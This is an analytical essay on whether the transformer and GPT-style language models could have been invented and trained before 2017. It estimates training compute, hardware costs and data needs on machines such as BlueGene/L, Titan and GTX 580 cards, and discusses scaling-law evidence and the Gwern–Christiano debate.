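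Self-attention lets a network process all the words in a sentence at once. For every word, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a word, it compares that word's query with the key of every word in the sentence, giving each pair a score. It converts the scores into weights that add up to one, then uses them to take a weighted average of all the values. In a sentence about laws "making the registration or voting process more difficult", the word "making" can draw directly on "difficult", however many words stand between them. The comparisons don't depend on one another, so the network can do them together by multiplying a few large matrices, which GPUs do very well.

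An LSTM layer needs 50 consecutive steps to process a 50-word sentence, while a self-attention layer needs a small, fixed number of steps for a sentence of any length. But attention compares every pair of words, so doubling the length of the text quadruples that part of the work. Both kinds of layer represent each token as a list of numbers. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that a self-attention layer still needs fewer operations than a recurrent one as long as the text has fewer tokens than this list has entries. The list had 512 entries in their smaller model, far more than the number of words in most sentences.

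The transformer's parallel design helps much less on a computer that does one operation at a time, because it has no idle capacity to use. A programmer with a single processor in 1990 would have gained only the direct links between distant words.

### Training times on older machines

Vaswani and colleagues trained two sizes of transformer to translate. The base model had 65 million parameters and took 12 hours to train on eight P100 graphics cards. The big one had 213 million and took three and a half days. They estimated the compute by multiplying the training time by the number of cards and by 9.5 trillion FLOP per second per card, which gives 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the base model and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for the big one.

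The table divides these totals by the speeds of three supercomputers, each the fastest in the world in its year.

| Machine | Peak FLOP per second | Base model, at peak | Base model, at 10% utilisation | Big model, at peak | Big model, at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 21 days | 7 months | 5 months | 4 years |
| BlueGene/L, 2005 | 3.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 hours | 1 day | 17 hours | 7 days |
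| Titan, 2012 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours |

The times at 10% utilisation are probably too long. A P100 can do only about 9.5 trillion FLOP per second when fully busy, so the totals from 2017 already include unused capacity, and dividing them by a machine's speed at 10% utilisation counts the idle time twice. With Epoch AI's lower count, which excludes the unused capacity, ASCI Red would have needed about 15 months to train the big model instead of four years.

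The Titan times are too short, for a different reason. Training the big model took 300,000 steps, and each step has to finish updating the parameters before the next can begin. A 14-minute run leaves less than three milliseconds per step for thousands of processors to share their updates to 213 million parameters. Nobody could have used all of Titan efficiently on one model this small, but its owners could have split the machine and trained many versions at once.

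Few researchers could use a machine like that, so the graphics cards in ordinary laboratories matter more. AlexNet's two GTX 580s together managed about 10¹² FLOP per second. At that speed, the base transformer would have taken two to six weeks to train and the big one three to nine months, depending on which FLOP count is right. Memory would have been tight. Training with Adam, the algorithm Vaswani and colleagues used, requires storing roughly four numbers per parameter, or about 1 gigabyte for the base model and 3.4 for the big one. A GTX 580 had 3 gigabytes, so one card could have held the base model with some room to spare, but not the big one.

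By 2015 no such compromise was necessary. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) describes recurrent networks with attention that took 7 to 10 days to train on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. The 2017 transformers learned English–German translation from a standard dataset of the same size. At the speed Vaswani and colleagues assume for a K40, a graphics card from 2013, one K40 would have trained the base transformer in about ten days. Researchers in 2015 were therefore already training LSTMs for about as long as the base transformer would have taken.

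The transformer would also have translated much better. On the BLEU scale, which measures how closely a translation matches one by a human, the best 2015 network in that comparison scored 20.9, just ahead of the 20.7 of an older, mostly non-neural system. The base transformer scored 27.3 on the same test. BLEU scores depend on how the scorer splits up the text, so the exact gap is uncertain, but differences in splitting are far too small to explain it.

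In 2005 a laboratory without a supercomputer could not have trained a transformer on this task. At the speed that Steinkraus and colleagues got from that year's graphics cards, training the base model would have taken 20 to 70 years. Someone would also have had to collect millions of translated sentences.

Other tasks needed less data. Vaswani and colleagues also trained a four-layer transformer to work out the grammatical structure of sentences, using about 40,000 examples from the Penn Treebank, a collection of marked-up newspaper text described in 1993. The transformer scored 91.3 out of 100, compared with 88.3 for an earlier recurrent network trained on the same examples and 90.4 for a well-known parser from 2006. The best parser of 2016, a network built specifically around grammar, scored 93.3. So the data for a respectable demonstration had existed for more than twenty years, and even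 a small dataset was enough to show the transformer's advantage over an ordinary recurrent network.

### How old were the parts?

Most of the transformer's parts already existed, as people who think it was overdue often point out, but the 2017 paper's bibliography shows how new they were. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network in 2014, and the Adam optimiser dates from the same year. Residual connections, which make deep networks trainable, came in 2015, and layer normalisation in 2016. Someone who combined them all as soon as layer normalisation appeared would have had the transformer about a year earlier.

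The argument that the transformer could have come earlier is stronger if its parts were easy to find. Attention is a few lines of arithmetic, and a residual connection is a single addition. Someone who knew the full design in 2012 could have written it all down without waiting for anyone else. But researchers who didn't know it would have had to discover several parts separately, and some of those parts solve problems that people only ran into once they were training deep networks on fast hardware.

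A much older precedent is the "fast weight programmer", which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in the early 1990s. In this design, one network changes the connections of another as the input arrives. Like attention, this lets parts of the input multiply one another instead of just adding up. The writer Gwern Branwen mentions these networks as an anticipation of the transformer in *You Could've Invented Transformers*, a proposal for a tutorial that would derive the design in small steps.

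Gwern's derivation starts with n-grams, which can't handle word combinations missing from their training data. The next step gives each word a list of numbers that places similar words close together, and a small neural network predicts the next word from the lists of the last few. A longer window would need too many parameters, so the network reuses the same filters at every position, as a convolutional network does. Information still has to pass through many layers to cross a long text, so the next step mixes all positions at once, first with fixed weights and then with weights that depend on the words. When the network calculates weights for each word over all the others, the result is self-attention. Adding information about word order and running several copies of attention in parallel gives something close to a transformer.

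Gwern calls this route an "imaginary history". It makes the invention look easy because each step solves an obvious problem with the one before, but he says that the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error. He also admits that the crucial move, from input-dependent filters to attention, isn't obvious. Two of his stepping stones are younger than the transformer. Dynamic convolutions, the input-dependent filters, appeared in 2019, and MLP-Mixer, the network with fixed mixing weights, appeared in 2021. Gwern has remarked that people seem to arrive at networks like MLP-Mixer by asking how much of a transformer they can remove. Like other discovery stories told backwards, his route helps explain the design but is weak evidence of how easily someone could have found it in 2010.

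The field might also have reached parallel training by simplifying recurrent networks. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) revisits the LSTM, from 1997, and a simpler relative from 2014. What an LSTM keeps and forgets depends partly on its summary of the previous words, so it has to process words one at a time. If what it keeps and forgets depends only on the current word, each update becomes a multiplication and an addition, and a computer can combine a long chain of such updates in parallel. The simplified networks did about as well as transformers on a range of fairly small tests.

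If that result holds up, it is evidence of a shortage of ideas, because researchers could have removed the LSTM's main bottleneck at almost any time after 1997 by deleting part of it, and nobody thought to. But small tests are weak evidence about large training runs, and most of the evidence for the transformer comes from large ones.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Some improvements save the same proportion of compute at every size of training run. A method that halves the compute needed for a small run also halves it for a large one. Other improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save a larger proportion as the run grows, so they may look unimpressive on a small machine but save a great deal of compute on a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, tested whether the transformer is a scale-dependent improvement.

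They compared three designs: a modern transformer, an early-style transformer, and an LSTM built to a strong recipe from 2017. For the early-style transformer, they undid four later refinements, including changes to how the network represents word order and how it keeps signals in a steady range. The transformers had between about 1.6 and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. The team trained all the models on the same web text and searched for good learning rates separately for each design, so that the LSTM was not limited to settings that suited transformers.

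They then measured how each design's loss, its error in predicting the next token, fell with more compute. Some error always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and they put this unavoidable part at 1.9. The rest followed a simple curve:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that differ between designs. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the early-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removed about 19% of the modern transformer's avoidable error but only 14% of the LSTM's.

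Although the difference in exponents is small, the LSTM's flatter curve means that it needs a growing multiple of the transformer's compute as the performance target becomes more demanding. If the exponents were equal, that multiple would stay constant. With these exponents, the transformer's compute-equivalent gain roughly doubles each time the compute spent on the LSTM rises tenfold.

| Comparison | Scale | Compute-equivalent gain |
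|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern transformer | A transformer run of about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9 |
| LSTM to modern transformer | A lower loss, which the transformer reaches at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 29 |
| LSTM to modern transformer | Typical compute of 2017 | About 77 |
| LSTM to early-style transformer with a poor balance of size and data | Typical compute of 2023, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 352 |

The growth from 77 to 352 understates how quickly the advantage increases, because the last row compares the LSTM with a weaker transformer than the other rows do. The two transformers had almost the same exponent, so most of the scale dependence came from replacing the LSTM, and the later refinements added a fairly constant advantage.

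Someone who invented the transformer before 2017 would have had the early-style version, not the modern one. In the curves Gundlach's team fitted, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the early one at the smallest scale in the table, so the early one was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM. In the individual training runs, the modern transformer was 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM and 2.7 times as efficient as the early transformer, so the early one was only about twice as efficient as the LSTM.

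A run of 10¹⁵ FLOP would have taken about a week on one of the 2005 graphics cards. Someone with such a card who hit on the transformer would have seen it match an LSTM while using between a sixth and half of the compute. That is a real gain, and Krizhevsky and colleagues did notice when ReLUs made AlexNet's test network learn six times faster. But the transformer's gain would hardly have suggested that the design would one day beat LSTMs by a factor of hundreds.

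The inventor might not have seen even a twofold advantage, because a first version rarely has good settings. In the MIT experiments, plain gradient descent, the standard training method before Adam and its relatives, needed 1.67 times as much compute as a modern version of Adam. The team also found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer with plain gradient descent and batches of more than 128 examples. Vaswani and colleagues' base model scored 25.8 BLEU on their development test, but 24.9 with one attention operation per layer instead of eight, 24.6 without dropout, and 23.7 with two layers instead of six. An inventor who made a few such choices badly could easily have lost the advantage and gone back to the LSTM.

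On even smaller machines, the transformer's advantage may disappear. If the fitted curves hold at smaller amounts of compute, the transformer and the LSTM perform equally well at around 10¹³ FLOP, and the LSTM does better below that. This extrapolation is rough, but it fits the suspicion that a transformer on a PDP-11 would have done worse on real text than older methods, since the digit-reversing run used hundreds of thousands of times less compute than 10¹³ FLOP.

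These results make the earliest feasible date less informative, because a person without the recipe would have needed some sign that the design was worth pursuing, and on cheap hardware that sign would have been weak. Gundlach's team concludes that limited compute can stop people from discovering such improvements as well as from using them.

### How far to trust the large numbers

The gain of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. A typical training run in 2023 used about 65,000 times as much compute.

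A small error in the exponents has a big effect over that distance. The team tested this on its total of 3,360 for all improvements since the LSTM. Making the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. A cruder test, which also shifts the curves within the range of the actual experiments, gives totals from 17 to more than two million.

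The LSTM's exponent is the less certain of the two. The curves fit the data closely, so the main uncertainty is whether someone could have trained the LSTMs better. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and nobody has put similar work into scaling LSTMs. The team tested a few obvious changes, but two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones, and dropout, which the 2017 recipe called for, hurt performance on such a large body of text. A better recipe could still exist, and it would shrink the gap.

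However, earlier work on speech recognition also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* puts the gain at 20 to 50 for runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, lower than 77 but not wildly different.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, got a much smaller number by another method. They collected published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, about 100 of them transformers, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and its year. They then added a term for whether the model was a transformer. Using a transformer lowered the avoidable part of the loss by 4.6%, the same reduction that 7.2 times as much compute would give. The 95% confidence interval for that compute multiple runs from 3.3 to 45.7.

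That estimate applies to runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. For runs of 10²² FLOP, Ho and colleagues get 6.6, while the MIT group gets 352 at nearly the same scale. Most of this fiftyfold disagreement probably comes from Ho and colleagues' formula, which gives transformers of every size the same percentage reduction in loss and so can capture almost none of an advantage that grows with compute. The data could not have shown much growth anyway, since hardly anyone trained a very large LSTM. Ho and colleagues warn that older designs can be more efficient than transformers in small runs, and that tests on longer texts might favour the transformer more.

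*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* credits Ho and colleagues with an estimated factor of 60, but this seems to be a mix-up. Ho and colleagues quote a factor of 61 from Hernandez and Brown, who compared the 2017 transformer with a 2014 translation network. Their figure therefore also includes everything else that improved in those three years.

Even the original translation results give very different estimates of how much compute the transformer saved. For English to German, the base transformer beat the best earlier single network with a sixth of its compute. It also beat Google's ensemble, which averages the output of several networks, with about one fifty-fifth of the compute. For English to French, the base model scored 38.1, below every rival with a listed score, although those rivals had used at least 30 times as much compute. Only the big transformer model set a new record.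 A team working on French with only enough compute to train the base model might have found the design mildly disappointing.

The disagreement about large runs matters for judging how much the transformer eventually contributed. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. At that pace, a 7.2-fold gain equals roughly two years of progress, and a 352-fold gain equals about six. The disagreement matters much less for whether someone would have recognised the value of an early transformer, because both estimates of the gain are below tenfold at the scale an early inventor could have used.

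### What would have happened without it?

In 2021 Gwern and Paul Christiano argued about how much the transformer had changed the course of the field. Christiano did not think replacing the LSTM was a big enough jump to count as the kind of breakthrough that makes a method suddenly start to scale. Gwern thought it was. He said that almost nobody had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, because larger ones gained so little. Without the transformer, he argued, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3 that failed, and the field would have entered a long plateau. He believed that anyone could observe this counterfactual "by simply looking", since no better recurrent network had appeared to take the transformer's place.

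Christiano replied that nobody can observe a counterfactual that way, and that what would have happened depends on what other researchers would have tried and how well it would have worked. He also pointed out that many people were already using LSTMs with attention by 2017. He asked whether, in Gwern's alternative world, attention never caught on after 2014 or everyone used it for years without once trying it alone. Christiano accepted that Gwern might be right about what would follow in such a world, but he had little interest in worlds he found implausible.

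Christiano has the stronger argument, that someone else would soon have found the transformer. He has described its history as taking the LSTM out of the LSTM with attention, and others were already close to doing so. In 2016 Parikh and colleagues used attention without a recurrent network to compare pairs of sentences. One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, then proposed replacing recurrence with attention in translation and co-wrote the transformer paper. Three other systems of 2016 and 2017, the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S, used convolutions instead of reading the input step by step. With so many people working on the same bottleneck, a delay of more than two or three years seems unlikely.

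Gwern observes that no better recurrent network appeared, but this is weak evidence for his plateau, because few people had a reason to look for one once transformers worked. The simplified LSTMs of 2024 suggest that better recurrent networks were possible, though nobody knows how well these LSTMs would have done at the size of GPT-3.

Gwern has the better argument about how valuable the design was. Later experiments at MIT found the flatter LSTM curve he had pointed to. Christiano said in another discussion that the size of the gains in the translation results surprised him, and he counted them as evidence against his general view that progress comes in many small steps. The two positions are more compatible than the exchange suggests, since an invention can be extremely valuable even if someone else would have found it within a year or two.

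That closeness also limits how much time faster thinking could have saved. Attention started to work in translation in 2014, on hardware that could already train a base transformer in about ten days. Researchers who thought much faster could have dropped the recurrent network in 2015, two years early, and would have seen a clear improvement immediately. To build the transformer by 2012, they would also have had to invent attention and a better training algorithm, and each test of the full design would have taken weeks on the graphics cards of the time. Before about 2009, they could have tested it only in runs so small that it would have looked, at best, a few times better than existing models.

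## Could GPT-style models have been trained in 2005 or 2012?

A GPT-style model is a large transformer language model. GPT-2 took about 40 times as much compute as the largest transformer of 2017, and GPT-3 took about 300 times as much as GPT-2. Someone in 2005 or 2012 who knew exactly how to build and train such a model would still have needed a fast machine with enough memory, a good network between its processors, a lot of text, and funding.

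### GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

GPT-2's training compute is uncertain. Dynomight compares four estimates, from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and settles on 10²¹. The lowest assumes one pass through the training text, but there were several. One of the two highest is actually for another model of the same size, trained on 14 times as much text. After an expansion in 2005, BlueGene/L could do 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so 10²¹ FLOP would have taken it 41 days. The lowest estimate gives 8 days and the highest 103.

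The speed of 2.8 × 10¹⁴ comes from Linpack, the TOP500's equation-solving test, and few programs run as fast. BlueGene/L's peak was 3.67 × 10¹⁴, according to Tom's Hardware's *It's a 'three-peat' for IBM's BlueGene/L in the Top 500 Supercomputers list*. *The Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (Moreira and Salapura, 2007) reports that QBox, a scientific program from the laboratory that owned the machine, ran at over 2 × 10¹⁴, a little more than half the peak.

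| Basis for the speed | Share of peak | Time for 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack | 76% | 41 days |
| QBox | 54% | 58 days |
| Lower end of the usual range for large training runs | 30% | 105 days |
| A team that does little to optimise | 10% | 10 months |

Modern chips save time by calculating with shorter, less precise numbers, but BlueGene/L's peak arithmetic speed was the same for short and long numbers. Two to four months is therefore a fairer estimate than 41 days, if the memory and the network could keep up.

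The machine had 65,536 nodes, small computers with two processors and 512 megabytes of memory each. Training GPT-2 with Adam requires about 24 gigabytes, at four numbers per parameter. No single node could have held that, but together the nodes had 32 terabytes, enough for more than a thousand copies. Suppose programmers had trained 512 copies, each spread over 128 nodes, with half a million tokens per training step. Each node's part of the model would have taken up about 190 megabytes, leaving the rest of its memory for intermediate results.

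Splitting a model this way requires two kinds of data exchange between nodes. First, the 512 copies have to combine their corrections after every step. Each node holds about 12 million parameters and receives about two numbers for each, or 94 megabytes in all. Gara, Blumrich and colleagues, in *Overview of the Blue Gene/L system architecture*, describe six links per node, each carrying 175 megabytes per second in each direction. Over a single link, this exchange would have taken about half a second. Second, the 128 nodes that share a copy have to add up partial results several times in every layer, which involves much more data. With GPT-2's 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per token, each node would have received about 2.5 gigabytes per step. This would have taken about 2.5 seconds using all six links, or 14 seconds using only one.

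The arithmetic of each step would have taken 26 seconds at half the peak speed, so the network would have slowed training without making it impractical. The whole run would have lasted roughly ten to fourteen weeks, ignoring congestion. Each node had direct links only to its six neighbours, and messages to other nodes passed through the ones in between, so a careless layout would have been slower. But physics simulations, like training, constantly add up numbers across the whole machine, and the designers had built a separate network to help with this.

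### Enough text in 2005?

One reader of dynomight's post doubted that anyone in 2005 could have collected as much text as GPT-2 was trained on, which was 40 gigabytes from about 8 million documents.

GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text amounts to about 7 billion words. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), a forum post about the consequences of GPT-3, estimates that the world's 130 million books contain over ten trillion words. At that average length, GPT-2's text would fill roughly 90,000 books. Large libraries held far more than that, but on paper. MIT FutureTech points out that digitizing print at scale requires good character recognition, which improves with computing power.

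The web was an easier source. In 2007 researchers at Google described language models built from counts of word sequences in up to two trillion tokens of text, roughly 200 times as much as OpenAI collected for GPT-2. A search company probably had enough text in 2005, while the weapons laboratory would have had to get it from such a company or crawl the web itself. Neither would have had years of votes by Reddit users to pick out the better pages, so the model might have been somewhat worse. Still, money and a few months of work could have supplied enough text for a model of GPT-2's size.

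### Sixteen million gaming cards

By 2012, far larger models were possible in theory. Erdil and Besiroglu asked how large a training run someone with an unlimited budget could have completed in three months on GTX 580s, the gaming cards used to train AlexNet. They used an Epoch AI simulator that looks for the best way to divide a run among many chips and calculates how fully the chips are used. A GTX 580 has a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP per second. They assumed that each machine held eight cards, and that each card could exchange 8 gigabytes per second with the others in its machine but only 1 gigabyte per second with cards elsewhere. They guessed some inputs, including network delays.

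The largest training run that could have kept the cards above 80% of their best sustainable utilisation was about 10²⁶ FLOP, which Erdil and Besiroglu describe as enough for a model as big as GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023. That run would have needed 16 million cards. At $300 each, they would have cost about $5 billion, compared with $400 million for the roughly 20,000 newer chips that trained GPT-4.

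The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* rounds this to ten times the cost of modern hardware. The true ratio depends on how much compute GPT-4 took, which The Decoder puts at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. At the lower end, a tenth as many old cards would have been enough, for about $500 million, which is hardly more than the newer chips cost. But the comparison makes the gaming cards look more practical than they were, because it leaves out everything else they would have required. Housing 16 million cards would have taken two million computers. A GTX 580 draws up to 244 watts, so the cards would have needed about 4 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. The $5 billion was also more than Nvidia's annual revenue at the time, about $4 billion, so the company would have needed years or many new production lines to make the cards.

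The simulator also assumes ideal conditions. If each card lasted five years on average, one of the 16 million would have failed about every ten seconds, and the software would have had to keep running despite the failures. By comparison, in 2012 Krizhevsky and colleagues were splitting a network across two cards by hand.

Training text would also have been scarce. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP suits a model with about 900 billion parameters trained on 18 trillion tokens, which is probably more text than all the world's books contain. Only a company with its own copy of much of the web could have attempted such a run.

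### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Multiplying the number of cards by their speed overestimates how fast a very large run can go, because much of training has to happen in order. Each step starts from the parameters produced by the previous step, and within a step each layer needs the output of the layer before. Only the rest of the work can be split among chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, explain the theory behind the simulator and calculate where splitting the work stops being effective.

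In the simulated run of 2012, the cards form 1,024 groups, each with its own copy of the model. The copies process different passages and combine their corrections after each step, a method called data parallelism. Each time, every copy must receive about two numbers per parameter, however little text it has processed. Doubling the number of copies without enlarging the batch (the text processed in one step) therefore halves the arithmetic each copy does but not the data it exchanges. With enough copies, the cards spend most of their time waiting for data.

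Within a group, 32 sets of cards hold successive layers of the model, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. The last set can't start until the others have passed something on, so engineers cut the batch into pieces and send them through one after another. With N sets of cards and m pieces, the share of time that cards sit idle in a simple pipeline is

idle share = (N − 1) / (N − 1 + m)

With 32 sets, the cards are idle 49% of the time if there are 32 pieces and 19% if there are 128. But with smaller pieces, each card fetches its parameters from memory more often for the same amount of work. Schedules published since 2021 reduce the idle time, and one from 2024 almost eliminates it. A team in 2012 would have needed those scheduling ideas as well as the transformer.

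Finally, 512 cards split the arithmetic of each layer. This is tensor parallelism, which the BlueGene/L example used within each copy. It causes heavy traffic because the cards must add up their partial results at every layer.

A larger batch would ease most of these problems by giving each card more work between exchanges. Unfortunately, larger batches stop being useful. The corrections from a small batch are noisy, since they depend on which passages happened to be in it, and a larger batch averages the noise away. Once the direction of the correction is clear, more text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from earlier work for the improvement that one step brings:

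improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + b_noise / b)

Here b is the batch size and b_noise measures how noisy the corrections are. When the two are equal, a step makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling the batch, and the number of cards with it, raises this to two-thirds, so twice the hardware yields only a third more progress per step. The useful batch size grows as models improve, but slowly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it rises with the sixth root of training compute, so a run a million times larger can use a batch only ten times larger. One set of experiments found growth closer to the cube root, which would allow much larger batches.

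Even with unlimited bandwidth, every message and every multiplication takes some minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that this delay alone limits the largest run that can keep its chips busy, which for an ordinary transformer is roughly

largest efficient run = (1/480) × (b × t / (L × d))² FLOP

where b is the batch size in tokens, t the length of the run, L the number of layers and d the delay per operation. For 4 million tokens, three months, 100 layers and 9 millionths of a second, the answer is about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Neither the speed of a chip nor the number of chips appears in the formula. In practice, limited bandwidth usually lowers utilisation sooner, from about 10²⁸ FLOP on standard hardware of 2024 and about 10²⁶ on the GTX 580.

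The old cards do surprisingly well because slow chips are easier to keep busy. A GTX 580 can do about 6,000 FLOP in the time it takes to exchange one number with a card in another machine. Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, the H100, can do about 20,000, so it needs more work per exchange to stay busy. Network speed therefore would not have prevented training GPT-2 or GPT-3 in 2012, and would have become a serious limit only at a scale nobody could have afforded.

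### Pricing a modern model on old machines

MIT FutureTech's 2026 essay estimates what training a model of 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost in the same period. For each old machine, it adds the purchase price to the electricity bill, divides the sum by the FLOP the machine could perform in its lifetime, and multiplies by 10²⁶.

| Machine | Main assumptions | Cost in today's dollars |
|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 500 FLOP per second for nine years | $9 billion trillion |
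| Titan, 2012 | $97 million, 25% utilisation, seven years | $12 billion |
| Rented H100s, 2026 | $1.50 per hour, 40% utilisation | $105 million |

ENIAC could not have trained a GPT-style model. Even GPT-2, which used a hundred-thousandth of the compute, would have taken it 60 billion years to train.

The $12 billion price on Titan is easier to misread. It pays for 67 Titans that all work on the same model from 2012 to 2019, each performing about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the assumed utilisation. No laboratory trains a model that way, because much better chips were on sale by 2019 and a team that had waited could have overtaken the original run. A 100-day run would have needed about 1,700 Titans, which would have cost around $165 billion at the prices of the time and drawn 14 gigawatts. The buyer could have used them for something else afterwards, but would have needed the money up front.

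That is more than thirty times the $5 billion that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated for gaming cards of the same year. Part of the difference is that Titan's price includes everything a working supercomputer needs. Another part is that Titan's official speed is for high-precision arithmetic, while Erdil and Besiroglu use the GTX 580's speed at lower precision, which is good enough for neural networks. Lower precision makes Titan's graphics chips about three times as fast and the GTX 580 eight times as fast. At lower precision, perhaps 600 Titans would have been enough. A realistic price for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2012 is therefore between $5 billion and several tens of billions.

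MIT FutureTech concludes that hardware efficiency was the main limit on AI over the past 70 years. Its figures strongly support this for the years before 2012. The cost of computation fell about 700 billion-fold between ENIAC and Titan (the essay gives 719 trillion, which does not match its own prices). But since 2012 the cost has fallen only 114-fold, and most of the growth in training runs has come from people's willingness to spend more, which cheaper hardware can't fully explain.

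### Why nobody tried

Dynomight explains the delay by analogy with the Romans, who never explored the Atlantic because they had no reason to. Suppose that after destroying Carthage in 146 BC, they had found a chest of gold labeled as coming from Gold Island, somewhere in the Atlantic, where there was lots more. They might well have learned to build better ships and gone to look for it. Similarly, people who know that a useful language model is possible will fund research that would otherwise seem foolish.

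Without a known payoff to justify a large investment, progress depended on a slow cycle. Cheaper computers let a few people run larger experiments, promising results attracted more researchers and money, and these led to better results. Dynomight thinks the uncertainty about the payoff began to lift around 2018. For the same reason, dynomight doubts that AI companies gain much safety by keeping their methods secret, because a public demonstration already reveals the most valuable fact, which is that the methods work.

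Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, begun in 2020, puts even more weight on belief. The scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a suitable simple design, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge if they train ever larger networks on more data. Gwern thinks this approach would have worked earlier, but that nobody would risk the compute and data it needed until a few believers had a few million dollars. He quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the AlexNet paper and a founder of OpenAI, who said the ideas were all there, but people lacked the data, the compute and the conviction that the combination would work. He also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who thought a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

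GPT-3 was a test of this view, because its success was public and other companies could afford to copy it. *Are we in an AI overhang?* put its cost at about $5 million for compute and perhaps $10 million for staff, when Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development. The post suggested that the world was in a hardware overhang and that projects a hundred times larger might follow within months. But in October 2020, five months after GPT-3, Gwern noted that nobody had announced an ordinary language model with even a tenth as many parameters. He argued that Google and its sister company DeepMind had the hardware, money and people, but did not believe in scaling.

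Five months is a short time to plan and train such a model, so their silence is weak evidence of what they believed. A reply under the overhang post two years later reported that both had moved enormously towards scaling. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took 30 to 300 times as much compute as GPT-3, if The Decoder's range is right. The demonstration did change what companies would pay for, as the Gold Island story predicts, but they took one to three years to act. Some of that delay was for practical reasons, not for lack of belief. The overhang post warned that a few projects of this size could use up Nvidia's supply of chips, and that connecting hundreds of thousands of them might be hard.

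Disbelief is therefore a good explanation for the delay, but it wasn't necessarily a mistake. In 2005 a funder had no sound reason to bet on a giant language model. Three and a half months on BlueGene/L would have cost about $12 million, assuming the machine lasted seven years and cost the $290 million that dynomight reports. The design was untested, and its chance of success was unknown. Many other ideas in AI had equally confident supporters, and funding all of them would have wasted most of the money. Even a success would have produced only GPT-2, which had no obvious commercial use.

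Gwern was very sceptical of scaling when he first took an interest in AI in 2004, and the arguments for it reminded him of numerology. A model that predicted text perfectly would have to understand a great deal, but it might have been impossible to train. It might have required more text than exists or a network too large to build, or improvement might have stopped early. As far as he knows, nobody made numerical predictions of what GPT-3 would be able to do.

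He also seems to have changed his mind about what an early believer could have achieved. In the essay he wrote that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at greater expense, but by 2021 he was arguing that a recurrent GPT-3 would have failed. The change matters because a funder in 2005 would have had to bet on a recurrent network or something older.

Someone who knew how to build a transformer could have used BlueGene/L to test whether the model's errors kept falling as it grew. Training runs of 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP would have taken little more than a day in total. Falling errors would have been a reason to fund a larger run, though small models write nonsense and a falling error rate isn't enough to predict what a larger model will be able to do. Without the transformer, the same experiments would have given less encouraging results.

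Access to powerful computers was a separate problem. In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers powerful enough for AI would exist long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for physics simulations. He expected AI to wait until the necessary power cost about $1,000. This fits well with AlexNet, which ran on two graphics cards that launched at $500 each.

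Moravec's point does not apply to every machine, though. *IBM* (2005), a news report on the supercomputer ranking of November 2005, lists a smaller BlueGene system in second place, with about a third of BlueGene/L's speed. IBM had this system in its own research centre and had built a pioneering statistical translation system in the late 1980s, making it one of the few organisations with both a suitable machine and a history of language research. Training GPT-2 on the smaller BlueGene would have taken about eleven months at 30% utilisation. IBM could have tried this without asking a weapons laboratory, but it had no more reason than anyone else to think the result would be worth using its best computer for a year.

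### Which limit applied when

The table compares three model sizes on the hardware of 2005 and 2012. The last row assumes that each GTX 580 runs at the speed it reached with AlexNet, about half the speed assumed in Epoch AI's simulation.

| Hardware | GPT-2, 10²¹ FLOP | GPT-3, 3 × 10²³ FLOP | A model of 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L, 2005, 30% utilisation | 3.5 months | 90 years | 29,000 years |
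| Titan, 2012, 25% utilisation | 2 days | 18 months | 470 years |
| GTX 580s for a 90-day run | 260 | 80,000 | 26 million |

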